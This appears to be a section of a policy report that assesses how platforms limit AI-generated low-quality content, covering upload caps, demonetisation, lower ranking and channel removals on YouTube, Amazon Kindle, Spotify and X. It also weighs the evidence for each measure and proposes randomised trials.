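Labels and watermarks do little when people already know that AI made the content. Grok posted its sexualised images from its own account, so their origin was already clear, and a label would not have undone the harm to the women shown. Fans of the adulterous strawberry already know she is not real, so a label gives them no new reason to stop watching. People can even feel attached to characters they know are artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study in which people who felt more connected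 to an AI influencer also had a stronger intention to buy the products it promoted.

But people sometimes enjoy a work because they are mistaken about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the art they liked to humans, whatever its real source. Its data can't show whether they liked the art because they thought a person had made it, or the reverse. If thinking a person made the art adds to its appeal, labels could hurt Facebook's image farms, which used captions like "Made it with my own hands", more than they hurt the makers of cat dramas.

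## Do limits on volume, pay and reach work?

Labels leave viewers to decide what to do about AI content. Platforms and model providers can also limit how much of it producers create, how much they earn from it and how many people see it. Some of these limits could in theory greatly reduce the share of bad outputs in feeds, but companies mostly report how much they removed, and hardly anyone has measured what viewers saw afterwards.

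### What each limit should do

| Limit | Who applies it | Intended effect | How a farm can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or fee on generation | Model provider | Fewer or more expensive attempts | Use another provider or an open-weights model |
| Cap on uploads | Platform | Fewer attempts per account | Open more accounts |
| Loss of pay | Platform | Less profit from copying hits | Sell courses, products or accounts |
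| Lower ranking | Platform | Fewer views per post, and fewer hits to copy | Imitate whatever the ranking system favours |
| Removal | Platform | No further views | Upload the material again |

Cutting every producer's volume equally would do little. If all producers in the earlier invented example halved their output, bad outputs would still make up 1% of production and 4.5% of views, so people who watched for as long as before would see just as many of them.

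A rate limit caps how much one account may generate or publish in a given time, so it mainly restricts the busiest accounts. In the earlier example, a farm that posts ten clips a day has a 63% chance of at least one hit in 100 days. A limit of three posts a day cuts that chance to 26%. But with four accounts, the farm can post 12 clips a day, which raises the chance to 70%.

Such a cap could also change the whole feed. Suppose each day 100 farms post ten copies of earlier hits each, while 1,000 other people post one original video each. Copies then make up half of production, and bad outputs settle at 37% of production and 73% of views, as in the earlier table. A limit of three posts a day cuts the farms' output from 1,000 to 300 and affects nobody else. Copies fall to 23% of production, and bad outputs settle at about 6% of production and 23% of views. This works only if the farms don't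 open more accounts.

Ranking bad outputs lower can work without any change in volume. Identifying them is difficult, but if a platform could do so and halve their views, their initial share of views would fall from 4.5% to 2.3%. If copies made up half of production, the bad outputs' long-run share would fall from 73% to 29%, because producers would have fewer bad hits to copy.

Removing a clip prevents more views the earlier it happens. If a clip gets 90% of its views in its first two days, a platform that deletes it on the third day prevents only the last 10%.

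### Caps on generation and uploads

There is little evidence on generation caps. When X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users, the number of images fell, but abusive requests continued.

Upload caps often allow more posts than a typical farm account makes. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes an operation with more than 29 accounts that published AI-generated videos about geopolitics between March and December 2025. Each channel generally posted about two videos a day, so a limit of three would not have affected it, although 29 such channels would produce about 58 a day. The operation relied heavily on one video tool, InVideo. A cap on how many videos each InVideo account could generate might have limited the operation, provided the operators made all their videos through a single account.

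In 2023 Amazon introduced one of the clearest upload caps, limiting users of Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing but wanted to prevent abuse. Amazon expected the limit to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception. It confirmed the number to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, and said it might adjust the limit.

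A cap of three titles a day still allows each account more than 1,000 books a year, far more than any person could write without help. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts monthly e-book releases on Amazon at 140,000 to 150,000 through 2023 and about 300,000 by late 2025. Around 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could produce 300,000 books a month. However, releases might have risen even faster without the cap.

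*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases but were used less than other books, judging by ratings and sales ranks. Most of the difference came from which authors used AI. The influx of AI books also increased the number of books with a modest readership and slightly raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay. The study did not measure the cap's effect, but these results suggest that a much tighter cap might have deprived readers of some books they liked.

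A low average can hide AI books that sell well, just as it can hide viral AI videos. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction, matched to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial AI text took top sales ranks from books in which a detector found no AI text. None of the books with substantial AI text disclosed the use of AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) explains how a surge in new books can hurt other authors even if most of those books are poor. When the number of titles grows faster than sales and top ranks, the average book gets less money and attention. A test of Amazon's cap would therefore need to track other authors' sales as well as the number of AI releases.

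### Flooding on Moltbook

Despite technical limits, spam bots on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, flooded a small share of posts with comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) identified 33,578 such posts, only 0.8% of the total. They carried roughly 10 million comments, about half of those in the dataset. Flooded posts averaged about 300 comments each, compared with between two and three for other posts.

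Many of the flooded posts had suspiciously round comment counts, such as 505, 1,005 or 2,005, which the paper attributes to rate limits in Moltbook's API. These limits evidently still allowed thousands of comments on a single post. When the researchers read some of the threads, they found a small number of automated accounts repeating themselves.

The researchers flagged a post with at least five stored comments if fewer than half of the comments were unique and fewer than a fifth came from different authors. Bots that used a language model to reword each comment could have escaped this test, so the true amount of flooding may be higher. The data counts comments posted by software, so it can't show how much spam people saw. It suggests that a limit on each request or account should come with a limit on how much activity one thread can receive from a few sources.

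### Taking away pay

Demonetisation removes a channel's or post's right to earn money without necessarily deleting it. It should discourage farms that depend on platform payments. At the cheapest list price from the TikTok study, a farm with a 1 in 200 chance of a hit has to earn about $160 per hit to break even. Ansheng's hits earn $170 to $280, which would just cover that. If the platform withheld pay for half of them, the average would fall to between $85 and $140, and the farm would lose money.

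Limits on pay also have an advantage over removal, because a platform can recover money after a violation but can't undo views. YouTube may withhold earnings connected with a violation, or deduct them from unpaid balances or future income. It applies its rule on mass-produced content to whole channels, so a few bad videos can cost a channel all its advertising income. Its reviewers can't check every video, but they may look at the newest, the most viewed and those with the most watch time, so a farm would find it hard to hide a hit among harmless uploads. YouTube also forbids owners of demonetised channels to open new ones to get round the penalty.

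In July 2026, YouTube published clearer guidance on what it won't pay for. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) describes three categories:

- Generic or repetitive content includes videos in which the same characters meet the same situation again and again, with the same outcome.
- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" content includes repeated scenes of animals in distress, and realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing in a fake celebrity death or natural disaster.
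- AI personas on sensitive topics include artificial "doctors", "lawyers" and financial experts who give advice.

The guidance distinguishes between several kinds of bad output that people call "slop". Some cat dramas could lose pay for being repetitive, and the invented storm farm for deceiving people, even though each of its clips was lawful. Channels that rely on emotional manipulation can lose pay whether or not they use AI, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*.

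However, a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that "our rules around content monetization have not changed." Comparing uploads before and after July 2026 is therefore a poor test of demonetisation, because any change might only reflect producers understanding the rules better.

YouTube has suspended one of its most popular AI slop channels from its payment programme, according to iFeng's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times article that also cites Kapwing's estimate that the channel earned as much as $4.25 million a year. The iFeng article does not report whether the channel then posted less or lost viewers. Suspending pay does not in itself stop YouTube from recommending the videos.

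Three weeks after the guidance appeared, *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described AI-made channels that invented stories of economic collapse in American states run by Democrats. One falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of shops in California. Some of the channels were drawing hundreds of thousands of views. They may have earned no advertising money, or YouTube may not have caught them yet. Political operators might also continue without pay, because they want to influence people.

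A pay rule can also target missing disclosure, as X's rule on undisclosed AI war videos does. Creators can keep their pay by adding a label, so such a rule could produce more labels without reducing the number of videos. Making manipulation costlier can also lower the quality of what people consume, as it does in the model by Immorlica and colleagues.

### Lower ranking

Spotify has lowered the ranking of both spam and artificial musicians. In September 2025, it announced a filter that would tag uploaders who used tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and would stop recommending their music. It planned to introduce the filter over several months to avoid penalising the wrong people.

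In August 2026, Spotify went further and said it would leave "AI Personas" out of its recommendations by default. An AI Persona is an artist profile that presents a photorealistic AI-generated person as the musician. Listeners can still search for these artists, and those who follow AI Personas may see them in their recommendations. Spotify started its reviews with artists whose audiences passed certain thresholds, which focuses the work on profiles that people visit. Artists who receive the badge after a review can appeal.

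This rule concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A farm could upload thousands of AI tracks under a cartoon logo without counting as an AI Persona, though the separate spam filter might catch it. A person who wrote songs by hand but hid their identity behind an AI-generated face could lose recommendations.

Spotify did not publish listening figures with either announcement. It could measure how well the rule works by comparing how often its recommendations led people to these artists before and after the change. Deezer publishes AI music's share of streams, but without a comparable figure from before it stopped recommending such music, that share doesn't show how much the change reduced listening.

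### Counting removals

YouTube's action against 16 large channels drew wide attention in January 2026. The channels had more than 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views in total, and all were on Kapwing's list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026). Two of them, one with AI-made *Dragon Ball* videos and the other with religious quizzes, accounted for about a third of the subscribers. Some channels disappeared entirely, while others lost all their videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* (2026).

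YouTube removed the channels after they had gained 4.7 billion views, so the removals could only prevent later views, which nobody has estimated. If YouTube showed the channels' former viewers other AI slop instead, their exposure may hardly have changed. Kapwing tested a new YouTube account in October 2025, before most of the removals. Repeating that test on many accounts would give at least a rough idea of whether new users now see less AI slop.

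Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger figure in an abstract on Google's research website, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They wrote that a system at a "major" online video platform had terminated 130,000 channels in six months, grouped in 50,000 clusters of accounts. The full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, contains no channel count and describes a system "designed for" video platforms. In a later version of the abstract, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) give results from an evaluation and mention neither the terminations nor a deployed system.

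Google has not confirmed that the platform was YouTube, according to Outlook Respawn. iFeng reports that YouTube, when asked about the research, said academic work did not reflect the many safeguards it uses to enforce its policies. The removals may well have happened on YouTube, but the public evidence for them is one abstract that Google has since replaced.

The system looks for farms that spread their work over several accounts, which would let them evade an upload cap. It uses technical signals and the timing of activity to group channels that probably share an owner or a script. It also checks for templated stories and inhumanly fast uploads. If the grouped channels also share the same kind of synthetic content, a language model judges them from summaries of their videos. The system acts automatically when the model is confident and sends doubtful cases to people.

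In tests on sexual content, the system's automatic decisions to penalise a channel were right 95% of the time, but they caught only 68% of the violations. Human reviewers might catch some of the rest. A second Google system, SAFE, uses several AI agents to investigate groups of channels. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that signals of coordination often miss cases. *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the three-page paper on SAFE contains no test results.

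Even if the figure of 130,000 is accurate, it is a poor measure of exposure, because most channels have very small audiences. If each had 1,000 lifetime views, together they would have had 130 million, less than 3% of what the 16 large channels had. A single network can reach far more people. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 linked channels that reached that total with sensational political videos. The channels posted near-identical videos, and eight stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Removing one channel would have left 25 others with much the same material.

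Other platforms' counts have the same weakness. Spotify removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the 12 months to September 2025, but it did not say how many were AI-made or how often people had played them. TikTok removed more than 377,000 videos in the first quarter of 2026 for breaking its AI rules, according to iFeng. A platform's removals could rise simply because farms uploaded more videos.

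An account can publish hundreds of posts before X suspends it. X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts in the study of Chinese-language spam by the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, but the accounts in the study had already published an average of nearly 700 posts of repeated text each.

That study also measured how other users responded, which is rare. When the coordinated accounts suddenly posted more, activity by accounts that amplified their posts rose only weakly and after a delay, and activity by accounts that reacted to them did not follow the surges. Many of the posts may therefore have reached few people outside the network. The posts that spread furthest contained explicit sexual material, so X might reduce exposure more by finding those early than by suspending the largest number of accounts.

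### Who else the limits affect

Enforcement can also hurt people who don't use AI. Many "faceless" creators narrate their videos without appearing on screen. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube's ranking now favours hosts on camera, and that faceless creators say the crackdown penalises their human-made work. Fewer views would usually mean less income, but no figures show how many creators lost money or how much.

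A visible face is also a poor sign of human work, since AI can generate a convincing one. A rule that rewarded faces could favour an AI "doctor" over a person who explains medicine in a voiceover.

Judging accounts in groups also risks penalising legitimate publishers. Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter about the creator business, warns that a legitimate media company may also use shared templates, common equipment and synchronised upload schedules. The terminated clusters averaged only 2.6 channels, so even a small publisher with the same programme in three languages might fit the pattern.

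Mathur and colleagues report that less than 1% of decisions were overturned. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out that 1% of 50,000 clusters would still be 500, and that the figure leaves out everyone who never appealed or appealed and lost. Mathur and colleagues' own tests suggest the rate could understate the errors. Automatic decisions had a precision of 92% to 95%, so 5% to 8% of the channels they flagged were innocent. If the same error rate applied to 130,000 terminations, 6,500 to 10,400 would be mistakes, compared with fewer than 1,300 at a rate below 1%. The real number could be lower, because the system also requires evidence of coordination and sends uncertain cases to people.

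A channel that wins its appeal may still have lost subscribers, and its videos may have lost their place in recommendations, while it was offline. Faster appeals would reduce this harm. So would recommending the channel less, instead of taking it offline, while a reviewer checks the case. That would still limit the reach of a real farm.

Detection tools can burden writers too. iFeng reported that when the newsletter service Substack introduced an AI detector, some writers complained that it wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated and forced them to prove they had written it themselves.

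Farms may move to another platform, as the makers of fruit dramas did. After episodes of *Fruit Love Island* disappeared from TikTok, copies appeared on Instagram. The first platform's figures would then improve, but the total audience for the material would stay the same. Strict limits could also leave the most organised farms with less competition, because small producers may find it harder to start again than a farm with dozens of accounts and an automated pipeline.

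### A trial of caps and pay

A platform could test which limits work by randomly assigning producers to four groups: no new limit, a cap on uploads, a delay in pay until a reviewer has checked the account, or both the cap and the delay. Accounts that seem to share an owner should go into the same group. Otherwise, a farm could move its uploads to its accounts without a cap.

The main result should be the share of views that go to bad outputs. Researchers would take a random sample of views instead of uploads, so that a video with a million views counted a million times as much as a video with one. Raters who didn't know which group a video came from would judge it separately for low quality, falsehood and harm. Viewers could help judge low quality. According to Constantin, YouTube is testing a survey that asks them to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, although critics question how accurate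 the answers will be.

The trial would have to be large because so few posts go viral. In the invented example, a million outputs include about 50 bad ones that go viral. Chance alone could make two groups of a million outputs each differ by about 20, so only a fall of roughly 40% or more would stand out. With ten million outputs in each group, a fall of about 12% would stand out. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter, so a big platform could collect that many quickly.

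A trial of limits on volume, pay or reach would need to run for months to give producers time to copy new hits, open more accounts or leave. Researchers should also check whether the same videos turn up on other platforms.

But comparing capped accounts with uncapped ones could exaggerate the benefit. If capped farms post less, the ranking system may fill their places in the feed with posts from uncapped farms. The capped group would then look much better than the rest, even though viewers saw as much bad content as before. To detect this, the platform could also introduce the limit in randomly chosen countries or languages and compare everything people see there with what people see elsewhere.

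Taking pay from random creators who had followed the rules would be unfair. A platform could instead test a limit it already plans to introduce, randomising only the order in which it applies the limit to producers. Spotify could have done this when it gradually introduced its spam filter, by applying the filter first to a random half of the uploaders it had identified as spammers and then comparing how often people heard each half's music.

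A platform that has already introduced a limit can still use its records to study the limit's effects. A system like the one Mathur and colleagues describe acts automatically when a channel's score passes a threshold. Channels just above and just below that threshold are probably similar, so comparing them could show whether enforcement made their owners stop, improve their videos or start again under another name. The comparison would be less informative about the largest farms, whose scores may be far from the threshold.
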